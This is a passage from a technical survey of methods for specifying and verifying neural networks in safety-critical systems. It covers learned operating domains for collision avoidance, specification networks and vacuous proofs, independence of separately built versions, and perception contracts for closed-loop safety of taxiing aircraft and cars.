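A poorly chosen threshold can cause severe false inclusion. In a test with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the learned domain included 86.4% of the points outside the true one. Calibration produces thresholds much closer to 1. In calibration tests on this domain and two simpler ones, the learned domains excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of the outside points. These results are encouraging, but all three domains were artificial, and calibration does not ensure similar results elsewhere.

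### Results for collision avoidance

Christensen and colleagues also tested the method on two experimental systems from the same family as ACAS Xu. The vertical system advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and the horizontal one advises it to turn. Both have a known domain, so the researchers compared it with the learned domain on a million sample conditions. They measured precision, the share of samples in the learned domain that are also in the known domain, and recall, the share of samples in the known domain that the learned domain includes.

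| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 7 |
| Records | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for 10% false exclusion | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Precision if every sample were accepted | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The high precision means the learned domains rarely extend beyond the permitted ranges. However, both known domains are boxes with no interactions between parameters. The comparison therefore does not test the method on such interactions, which make domains hard for experts to write.

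The domains excluded 41% and 54% of the valid samples, despite a target of 10% false exclusion. That target applies to new records that resemble the old ones, whereas half of the test samples came from all over the box, including large parts that the records don't cover. Even the lowest threshold gave a recall of only 0.633 and 0.655, so most of the loss comes from these gaps in the records. A monitor based on these domains would rarely interrupt routine flights but would often switch the system off in unusual encounters, which could remove collision-avoidance advice just when the pilot needs it.

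A further experiment tested a domain with a hole in it. It excluded from the vertical system's domain all states in which the two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The false-positive rate was the fraction of held-out points from this region that a method wrongly included. It was 0.547 for the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records, and 0.042 for the kernel method. Adding known points from the region as examples of states outside the domain reduced the kernel method's rate to 0.0055.

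The convex hull does badly here because it fills in any hole surrounded by records, and it is also a weak baseline. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with standard ways of estimating where data are dense, using five artificial domains. A Gaussian mixture model, one of these standard methods, scored slightly higher than theirs on all five. They do not claim better accuracy than such methods, but prefer their own because it gives the same domain whatever the order of the records and excludes points known to lie outside the domain.

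The best rate, 0.0055, required examples from the region that the specification should exclude. The vertical system's records included 62,192 such examples, but engineers will usually have few records of truly dangerous conditions, and the method guarantees to exclude only the outside points it is given. Someone also has to label those points, so part of the specification still comes from human judgement.

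### Dense data and safe conditions

Those 62,192 records also show a more basic limit of the method. Until the researchers declared the region outside the domain, the method treated its records as anchors like any others and extended the learned domain around them. Christensen and colleagues state that the domain reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If drivers often speed in fog, a domain fitted to their trips will include speeding in fog. It will also leave out safe conditions that nobody has recorded.

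The network f may not have learned to handle a region even if the data there is dense. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network that achieved the best overall training score but failed to learn one particular traffic sign. Because the sign belongs to the domain, a domain check would let the car drive past it. Christensen and colleagues therefore treat their domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and leave the system's safety within it to a separate assessment.

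Learning the domain from data also reverses the usual order of work. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for engineers to start with a validated domain and sample their data from it. They can then compare the data with the domain and notice, for example, that the data include no landings in snow. If they derive the domain from the data, the comparison cannot reveal this gap, because snow is missing from both. A monitor would at least switch the system off when it snowed, if a parameter in the domain registers snow.

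### Experts who use data to correct the domain

Kaakai and colleagues, from the aviation industry and NASA, have experts define the operating domain and use data to find their mistakes. In the take-off example, experts set the upper speed limit at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it. When the data include such a take-off, the engineers have to decide whether to exclude cargo aircraft or raise the limit. They may also find too few take-offs from below sea level to train a network, in which case they restrict the network to higher altitudes and let another part of the system handle the rest. In the kernel method, a record labelled as valid becomes another anchor, and nobody has to ask why it lies outside the expected range.

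Some errors escape both approaches. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling mistake that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The false value lies well inside the take-off domain, and the record looks like any other. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how mislabelled records affect their method.

A missing parameter is harder to handle. The take-off domain includes only altitude and Mach number. Mach number also depends on air temperature, so a network trained on data from a cool climate may respond wrongly in hot weather, even when both parameters are within their ranges. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelty data and warn that a monitor may be unable to detect them, because if it could, the engineers would already have included the relevant quantity as a parameter. More records would not help the kernel method either, because it represents a hot day and a cold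 day with the same altitude and Mach number as the same point. Someone who understands the aircraft has to realise that temperature matters. A monitor can still catch the consequence if the network's output leaves its permitted range.

Neither approach yet takes full account of how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why this matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. Both testers covered the whole domain, but neither measured the accuracy a German customer would get, which is 90.7% with the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany.

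Wiesbrock's remedy adds probabilities to a domain that experts have written. The experts state how common each condition is on its own and describe the main dependencies, such as summer being warmer than winter. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination of conditions. This gives experts a practical way to describe interactions, which Wiesbrock demonstrates for automatic trains, but the result still depends on their knowing which conditions affect each other.

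### Neural networks as guards of the domain

Many researchers have also trained neural networks to detect when conditions leave the domain, but Christensen and colleagues left these detectors out of their comparison. They argue that a neural detector would need its own training and evidence of safety, and that this evidence would hold only within some domain. Engineers would then have to specify that domain too, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve.

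By this argument, the kernel method also needs evidence, since it too is a model fitted to data. But it is much easier to inspect, because an engineer can trace each decision to the records near the current condition, and rebuilding the domain from the same data gives the same result. A neural detector has neither property by default. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer the simpler kernel method wherever a few measured quantities describe the domain.

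Many domains include conditions that no simple instrument measures, such as worn lane markings or a damaged road surface. A kernel method can take these as parameters only if another system, usually a neural network, first recognises them in camera images. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could do this. They collected ten images for each of 232 road features and conditions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the main feature or condition in 73% of the images. The researchers consider this accuracy too low for a car that relies on the model alone, but useful for checking a route in advance, when people can catch the errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

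Their experiments also show how errors build up when one learned judgement depends on another. GPT-4o identified 40% of the conditions when given a simple list of all of them, but only 22% when it first had to classify the type of road and then choose among the conditions that fit that type, because a mistake about the road led to further mistakes. A kernel domain whose parameters come from a neural network has a similar weakness, since a wrong reading can place a dangerous condition well inside the domain.

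Engineers can limit this risk by letting a neural detector withdraw permission but not grant it. If the system may run only when both the kernel domain and the detector allow it, adding the detector cannot create new false inclusions. It can still cause unnecessary stops, so engineers would have to show that these are safe and rare enough.

Regulators can avoid the problem by defining the domain more coarsely. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless cars from operating on freeways after several had driven into active work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction also covers the long stretches of freeway without roadworks. A car can determine from a map whether it is on a freeway, but it would have to recognise work zones to avoid them.

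## Neural networks that state the required property

Roadworks can limit where a car may drive itself, but they can also be part of the requirement, as in "slow down in a work zone". A specification network g can then replace a definition of a work zone, as it did for stop signs. Xie and colleagues call this approach neuro-symbolic verification because each property is a logical formula that contains neural networks.

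### One constraint problem over two networks

A property in their format has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the outputs. The stop-sign rule reads

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

The first part gives both networks the same image. The second runs f and g and stores their outputs as y₁ and y₂. The third requires f to output "decelerate" whenever g outputs "yes". A property can include several specification networks or run the same network twice.

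To check the rule, the verifier turns both networks into constraints, as in the earlier example with two neurons, and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". If there is none, the rule holds for every image. In the paper's Theorem 1 as printed, f has the property if and only if the negated condition is satisfiable. This should be "unsatisfiable", which agrees with the paper's explanation of the method.

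Suppose an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, which measures how clearly a sign shows. The network f outputs "decelerate" if x is at least 0.5, and g outputs "yes" if x is at least 0.6. A counterexample would need an x that is at least 0.6 and below 0.5, which is impossible, so the verifier proves the rule. But if real stop signs can have any x from 0.4 upwards, the car drives past signs with x between 0.4 and 0.5. The proof is correct but does not reveal this failure, because g misses these signs too.

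Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou, an existing verifier, and needed to change little of its core. Other tools have been slower to support such properties. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge f and g into one file and verify that instead of the file they deployed. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version that allows several networks in one query.

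Size is the harder constraint, because the verifier has to reason about g as well as f. A good stop-sign detector is a large network, so a network small enough to verify easily may detect stop signs poorly.

### Keeping the proof to familiar inputs

The stop-sign rule puts no limit on x, so its counterexamples may be noise that no camera would record. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues use a second kind of specification network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. It usually succeeds with images like those in its training data and does badly with others. With an autoencoder as g, the property becomes

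{true} y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) {d(x, y₂) ≤ ε → P(x, y₁)}.

Here P is the property of interest, "true" means that the first part allows any input, and d is the largest difference between a pixel and its rebuilt value. The proof covers only the images that the autoencoder rebuilds to within ε.

Adding the autoencoder made the counterexamples more useful. Without it, the counterexamples for handwritten digits were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that looked close to the original data. The two they show from the version with the autoencoder look much more like digits.

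Like a generator, the autoencoder describes a learned set of inputs, but membership is easier to check. One run of the autoencoder shows whether a camera image belongs to the set, so a monitor could check images while the car is driving. Checking membership with a generator requires a search for the closest image it can produce.

The set may still leave out many real images. In the digit experiments, the autoencoder had 10 hidden neurons for 196 pixels, and ε ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network this small probably cannot reconstruct every pixel of most real digits to within ε. Xie and colleagues do not report what share of real digits meets the condition.

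### What the experiments proved

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on German traffic signs:

- If g detects a particular digit or sign, f outputs that class.
- If the autoencoder rebuilds the image to within ε and f outputs a given class, f does so with a confidence above some threshold.
- Two networks trained for the same task give outputs that differ by at most ε.

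They repeated every experiment with five sets of networks, for a total of 2,200 tasks, 2,000 of them about confidence. All the networks were tiny. The traffic-sign detectors used as g had three hidden layers of five neurons each, and the classifiers they checked had three layers of 12 each.

The tool ran out of time on one MNIST task and found counterexamples in all the others. This is unsurprising because the researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties. On traffic signs, it found counterexamples to the second and third properties in every task, but it proved the first property for all the networks, in 50 tasks. These were the only proofs in the evaluation.

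Xie and colleagues believe that these proofs were possible because the traffic-sign images had a low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. However, the digit images in the confidence tasks were even smaller, at 14 by 14, and all of those tasks produced counterexamples. This suggests that low resolution alone is not enough, though the comparison is inconclusive because the confidence tasks tested a different property. Another explanation is also possible.

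### Rules that nothing triggers

An "if … then" statement is vacuously true when its "if" part is never met. If g never outputs "yes", then "if g outputs yes, f brakes" holds for any f, including one that never brakes. In the invented example, this would happen if g required x to be at least 1.1.

Chip designers have known about this problem for decades. The rule "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement" holds vacuously for a circuit that never issues a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites Beer and colleagues' finding that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

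The 50 traffic-sign proofs could be vacuous. The verifier had to rule out disagreement on every array of 256 numbers, including noise, and two separately trained networks would normally disagree on some of them, as they did on the digits. A g that never outputs "yes" would explain the lack of disagreement, and training can easily produce one. If the 43 kinds of sign in the collection were equally common, a detector for one kind could always output "no" and still be right on about 98% of images. Xie and colleagues report neither the accuracy of their specification networks nor any image on which the traffic-sign detectors output "yes", so the paper does not establish whether the proofs are vacuous.

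The verifier can check whether the rule is vacuous by searching for any x on which g outputs "yes". This should take little compute, and it is easier than the original problem because it doesn't involve f. But the check is weak, because g might output "yes" only on noise. A better check is to run g on labelled photographs of stop signs and count how many it detects. If it detects 2% of them, the rule is not vacuous, but the proof covers only those 2%.

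A counterexample, by contrast, always shows that some input triggered the rule. Vacuity is therefore a danger only when verification succeeds, which is when engineers have the least reason to look for mistakes.

### Where the errors of g go

The effect of an error in g depends on whether the image really shows a stop sign. The table assumes that f should brake for stop signs and nothing else.

| | Image shows a stop sign | Image shows no stop sign |
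|---|---|---|
| g right, f right | The rule holds | The rule does not apply |
| g right, f wrong | Counterexample: a real fault | The rule does not apply, and f brakes needlessly |
| g wrong, f right | The rule does not apply, but f brakes anyway | Counterexample: a false alarm |
| g wrong, f wrong | The rule does not apply, and f drives past the sign | The rule holds, and f brakes needlessly |

False alarms waste time, but a person can recognize them by seeing that the image the verifier returns contains no stop sign. When both networks miss a sign, the verifier does not return the image, so f goes unchecked on it. The rule also never detects needless braking; doing so would require a second rule specifying when f must not brake.

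Engineers can shift errors from one kind to the other by changing how readily g outputs "yes". In the invented example, lowering the threshold of g from 0.6 to 0.3 makes it detect every real sign, so the verifier now finds the fault, for instance at x = 0.45. But after engineers correct f to brake from 0.4 upwards, the verifier still returns false alarms such as x = 0.35, and f could pass only by braking for some things that are not stop signs. Raising the threshold makes proofs easier to obtain but less useful. Anyone who chooses g by how often verification succeeds will therefore tend to choose one that misses signs, much as with the collapsed generator in the taxiing study.

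Once a proof covers all images, f can drive past a sign only if g misses it too. The value of this guarantee depends on how many signs g misses and whether f fails on the same ones.

### Separate training and shared mistakes

To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. If f and g each missed 1% of signs independently, g would detect 99% of the signs that f missed, leaving only 1 sign in 10,000 that both missed. Software engineers have long asked whether developing systems separately makes their errors independent.

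In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority output. The benefit depends on the programs rarely failing on the same input. Some engineers also proposed running two programs on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed. Verification against g similarly relies on agreement.

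Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

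The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

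Programs from the two universities often failed together, so where the programmers trained did not explain the pattern. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes.

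The advice to use different data for g is still sound. If the photographs used to train f contain no signs in snow, or have some signs labelled wrongly, a second collection may not share the defect. But a sign half hidden by a branch or facing a low sun is hard for any detector, whatever its training data. As an illustration, if joint misses were ten times as common as independence implies, g would detect 90% of the signs that f misses in the example above, instead of 99%. Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one application and may not extend to other programs, let alone to neural networks. They conclude only that the gain from several versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that several versions are useless.

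Engineers therefore have to measure how often f and g fail together, on labelled images that neither network has seen. This works for common errors, but very rare ones would require too many images. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently. Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, but these versions may also share mistakes.

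### Specifications taken from the network itself

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) take the specification from f itself instead of using a second network. They start from the premise that robustness proofs guarantee little about new images. In one of their examples, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. But changing the training image's pixels by at most 0.2 each can make the network classify it as an 8, so no robustness proof around the training image can extend as far as the test image.

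Their alternative uses the states of the ReLUs. For each digit, they record which neurons are active on at least a share δ of that digit's training images, and which are inactive on at least that share. These neurons and their states form the digit's activation pattern. The verifier then tries to prove that f outputs 1 for every image that follows the pattern for 1. Because the pattern fixes the states of many neurons, the verifier also has fewer cases to check.

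A lower δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. With δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 covered 1,124 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, but also 8 images of other digits, and the verifier found counterexamples. With δ = 0.99, it covered 959 (84%), and the verifier proved the property for every possible image that follows the pattern. With δ = 0.9, it covered 11%. The patterns for the other digits at δ = 0.99 covered between 71% and 82% of their test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, no pattern held for all the images of a class, and the researchers combined looser patterns with limits on how far each pixel may change.

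Geng and colleagues also proved that, with δ = 0.99, no image can follow the patterns of two different digits. This shows that the specifications are consistent with one another, though not that they are correct. The same consistency would be hard to prove for a set of separately trained detectors.

Because the patterns come from f, they can contain its mistakes. If f had learned to classify every 7 with a short bar as a 1, those images would probably follow the pattern for 1, and the proof would confirm that f outputs 1 for them. The paper reports that no test image of another digit followed the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99, but it also shows an image labelled 7 on which its verified pattern for 1 disagrees with the label. The paper describes such images as ambiguous to people too. They may be, but the proof doesn't show whether the label or the network is right. It does show that f gives the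 same answer whenever it is in a certain internal state, and a monitor can check for that state on every new image.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

Vision-language models let people write specifications in words. CLIP, a widely used example, converts images and captions into lists of numbers, and gives similar lists to an image and a caption that fit together. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to define concepts. For instance, they define "metallic" by averaging the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They can then state properties such as "if the network f outputs truck, the image matches wheels more closely than ears".

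A verifier would normally have to reason about CLIP's image network as well as f, which would be far too slow. To avoid this, Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map that converts the internal features of f into CLIP's features, and measure each concept on the converted features. The verifier then needs only the map and the last layer of f, and each query takes a few seconds, even though f is a ResNet-18. They state that the proofs are sound only for the concepts as this map defines them.

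The shortcut also makes the specification depend on f. In one example, f misclassifies a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP on its own classifies the photograph correctly, but it also outputs "ship" when given the converted features of f. A specification built on these features would miss the error because the image resembles a ship in them.

A follow-up study by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, allows an estimate of how often this happens. They examined images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified. For about 40% of the ordinary errors, CLIP gave a different answer from the converted features than from the image itself. For the other 60% the answers matched, so the mistake arose in the last layer of f and the concepts could still expose it. For images altered to deceive the network, the answers differed in about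 90% of the errors.

Mangal and colleagues succeeded in proving their properties only in small regions. They drew boxes around the features of images that f classifies as trucks or cars, and tried to prove that the expected concepts hold throughout each box. Larger boxes contained violations, many of which they attributed to feature values that no real image would produce. Three of the smallest boxes satisfied every property, but each contained only a single input, so each proof, though not strictly vacuous, covers no more than one test would.

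Hu and colleagues have moved from proving properties to checking networks while they run. They compare the concepts in a new image with those typical of correct and incorrect answers, and detect errors with about 80% accuracy. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses CLIP in a similar way to explain what a network does.

### Requirements written in English

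*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) lets users write a requirement in ordinary language, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object, "beak", and the operation, "occlude". A second model finds the beak in a photograph and draws a box around it. A program then writes a standard robustness property, in which the pixels inside the box may change but f's answer must stay the same.

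In tests on photographs of birds and a table of credit applicants, the language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of cases and the operation in 95% to 100%. The detector was much less reliable at finding the object in the photograph. Its best single setting succeeded in 55% of cases and its worst in 23%. At least one setting found the right place in 83% of cases, but a user would have to know which one.

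The effect of a wrong box depends on where it lies. A box that contains the whole beak and some of the background makes the property stricter than necessary, so a proof still covers the beak. A box that covers half the beak leaves the other half unchecked. If the box lies on a wing, the verifier may correctly prove that f tolerates changes to the wing, and the user will mistake this for a proof about the beak.

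Elboher and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the user to approve the box before the verifier runs. Approval is practical because each specification concerns one photograph, and anyone can see whether a box surrounds a beak. However, each proof covers only changes to that photograph. A specification network such as g applies to every possible image, so nobody can check all of its answers in advance.

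## Learned summaries of perception in closed-loop proofs

A vision network can misread many images without endangering the car, because the controller gets a new estimate several times a second and can correct a small steering error before it becomes dangerous. But a few bad readings at the wrong moment can still cause a crash, and a proof about single images does not show which errors are dangerous. To prove that a car stays in its lane, engineers have to analyze the whole closed loop. Many do so by replacing the camera and the vision network with a perception abstraction, which is a summary of their behavior fitted to data.

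### Why the camera drops out of the proof

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway, has 24 layers and processes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It outputs two estimates, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The controller receives nothing else, so a proof about the aircraft's path can ignore the images if there is a reliable summary of which estimates may occur in each state. The size of that summary depends on the number of states and estimates, not on the size of the network. Engineers also don't need a model of the camera. A proof that uses a generator has to carry its bounds through two networks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also carries bounds through two networks, and it replaces perception with a learned latent-variable model.

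Let x be the state of the vehicle, e the environment (light, weather, road surface), and M(x) the set of estimates that the abstraction allows in state x. Let I be a set of safe states. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions that a proof needs:

- Correctness: for every x in I and every estimate in M(x), the next state is again in I.
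- Conformance: for every x in I and every environment e, the network's real estimate lies in M(x).

If the vehicle starts in I, conformance ensures that its first estimate is in M(x), and correctness then ensures that the next state is in I. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle never leaves I. Ordinary verification tools can handle correctness because it involves only the controller, the equations of motion and M. Conformance is a claim about a real camera in all the conditions in which it will operate. As with any over-approximation, a larger M makes conformance more likely but correctness harder to prove.

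### Sets whose size comes from the safety requirement

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) built such an abstraction for a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software uses them to estimate the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller then steers by the angle ψ + arctan(Kd/v), up to a maximum, where v is the speed and K is a constant.

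The researchers divided the states into cells and gave each cell its own rule. For a true pair of values z*, M(x) is a disc with centre Az* + b and radius r. They fitted A and b by linear regression on simulated images, so the centre reflects the network's typical bias in that cell. They based r on the safety requirement. A solver searches all the states in the cell for the unsafe estimate closest to the centre, and r is slightly less than the distance between the two.

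In an invented one-dimensional example, a car is y metres to the right of the lane centre, the network estimates this offset as z, and one control step moves the car to y − 0.5z. The car must never end a step further from the lane centre than it began. At y = 1, this holds for estimates between 0 and 4. If the network's estimates are 10% too low on average, the allowed set is centred on 0.9. The nearest unsafe estimates lie just below 0, so the radius is about 0.9 and the set runs from 0 to 1.8. At y = 0.1, the same calculation gives a set from 0 to 0.18. A network with errors of 20 centimetres therefore conforms when the car is a metre off centre, but often fails to when the car is 10 centimetres off.

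The abstract car is safe by construction, since no disc contains an unsafe estimate. It would be safe even with a badly trained network. Such a network would often give estimates outside the discs, but the abstract car never receives them. If the centre of a disc is unsafe, the allowed set can be empty, and the proof then holds vacuously. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the network is good, and all of that evidence has to come from conformance.

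Hsieh and colleagues checked correctness thoroughly. They inserted the abstraction into C code for the controller and the car's motion, then verified the result with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs. They checked the code because a proof about the formulas may not hold for it. They did not try to prove conformance, arguing that the network's dependence on the environment is too poorly understood. Instead, they measured how well the network fits the discs.

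### How often real estimates stayed inside

The researchers define precision as the share of test images for which the network's estimate lies inside the disc. The cells covered headings up to 15 degrees to either side and positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre, with the lane boundary at 2 metres. To fit the discs, they used at least 300 images per cell, showing roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. They repeated the analysis with 40, 80 and 160 cells.

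With 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several. Smaller cells did better because a straight-line fit suits a smaller region and because one bad state shrinks the disc for fewer others. But precision was very low in a band of cells, including those in which the car is centred and pointing straight ahead. The researchers required the tracking error never to increase, and, as in the invented example, almost any misreading increases an error that is near zero. The band also included states in which the car is off centre but already heading back, because the two terms in the steering formula then cancel and the tracking error is close to zero. When the researchers measured tracking error by distance alone, the band moved to the states near the lane centre, which supports their explanation that the requirement causes the band.

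The researchers consider the failures at the centre unimportant because a centred car is in no danger. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Once an estimate falls outside its disc, the step-by-step argument no longer applies, and the proof doesn't limit where the car goes next. To close this gap, the proof would need a requirement that tolerates small movements near the centre, and the researchers suggest looking for one.

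Even 90% precision is low for this purpose, because a camera that delivers ten images a second would produce an estimate outside the disc about once a second. Precision also depends on the test conditions, and it rose when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads. They warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because they sampled states and conditions evenly and nobody knows how often each occurs in real driving. A second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco, gave nearly the same pattern.

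### From contracts to corrections

Later work calls an abstraction that meets both conditions a perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the contract using both data and the safety requirement, and applies it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis identifies the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely, as well as conditions that could make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun. It therefore helps define an operating domain as well as verify the system within one.

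A contract is hard to use while the vehicle is moving because it lists the allowed estimates for each true state, and the vehicle has only its camera-based estimate of that state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the direction and uses a learned map from each estimate to its likely error. Miao and colleagues use a similar idea to correct perception during driving. For each estimate, they compute the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in this set. If the network estimates that a car is 30 metres ahead in fog, and the true distance could be from 18 to 35 metres, the controller responds as if the car were 18 metres away.

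The safety proof by Miao and colleagues assumes that a command safe in one state is also safe in any less risky state. Their controller chooses a command for the riskiest state in a set of possible states, so the command is safe if the set always contains the true state. But the set comes from another learned model, a Bayesian neural network. Its weights are random, so repeated runs on the same estimate give a spread of possible states. Miao and colleagues trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving.

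The tests covered 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. With perfect perception it was safe in all 54. With the real vision networks it was unsafe in 45, all the scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe, and in those 33 the car took only 2.8% longer on average.

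Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that in each one the true state was sometimes outside the learned set. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The theorem requires 100%, and the researchers note that any other method of learning the set from data would face the same problem. The choice of controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller and none with another, although all three controllers used the same vision networks and learned set. Some controllers may recover better from a brief error, or may steer the car into fewer states where the set is wrong.

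### Requirements that need no data

Engineers can also start from the controller and calculate how much perception error the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of a taxiing aircraft in which the perception estimates can at first take any value. An algorithm then works backwards from the error states, in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned by more than 35 degrees, and removes every estimate that would lead to one. The remaining estimates define the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive requirement on perception that still guarantees safety.

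This requirement allows harmless mistakes. For example, if the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right, the only safe command is a left turn. In the coarsest model, three of the nine possible combinations of estimated position and heading produce a left turn. Two of those three are wrong estimates, and a test that requires the exact state would count them as failures.

The requirement is calculated without data, so it is not a learned specification, but it depends on the model of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The researchers say it is infeasible to prove that the real network and camera meet the requirement, and propose a monitor that stops the aircraft as soon as the estimates violate it. The monitor has no access to the true position, but it can calculate where the aircraft should be from the sequence of estimates, because motion in the model is deterministic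 and the starting position is known. If a gust or a worn tyre makes the real aircraft move differently from the model, the monitor's guarantee no longer holds.

With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1 as taxiing time grows, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A requirement that the network must never violate is therefore too strict for current networks, and the next step is to determine how often they violate it and what happens when they do.

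### Counting errors instead of excluding them

A probabilistic abstraction gives each possible estimate a probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues had already built one for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and recorded how often it gave each estimate in each true state, in a table called a confusion matrix. In 7,035 of the images the aircraft pointed straight ahead. TaxiNet classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right, so the abstraction gives these estimates probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

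The researchers use these numbers to model the closed loop as a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network places it at the centre with a probability of 0.842, right of centre with 0.148 and left of centre with 0.010. The researchers treat errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of each combination is the product of its position and heading probabilities. Looking up the controller's command for each combination gives a probability of 0.61 that the aircraft correctly goes straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. About 0.05 of the 0.61 comes from pairs of errors that cancel, mostly when the network places the aircraft too far right and also reads it as pointing left.

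PRISM, a program for analysing such models, then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second. The calculation is exact for the Markov chain, but the researchers assume that the images are independent samples of what the camera will see and that these conditions do not change over time.

The probabilities are also only estimates from a finite sample. In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, TaxiNet never classified it as pointing right, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. But a network that made the error in 0.14% of images would have a one-in-twenty chance of making none in a sample of that size. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for sampling error with confidence intervals on the final result. Their tool could not analyze more than four steps within two hours,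 and they left out all transitions absent from the data.

More data does not help if it mixes conditions that engineers should keep separate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers computed the highest probability of an error within 40 steps for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

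| Lighting | Highest probability of straying too far from the centreline |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
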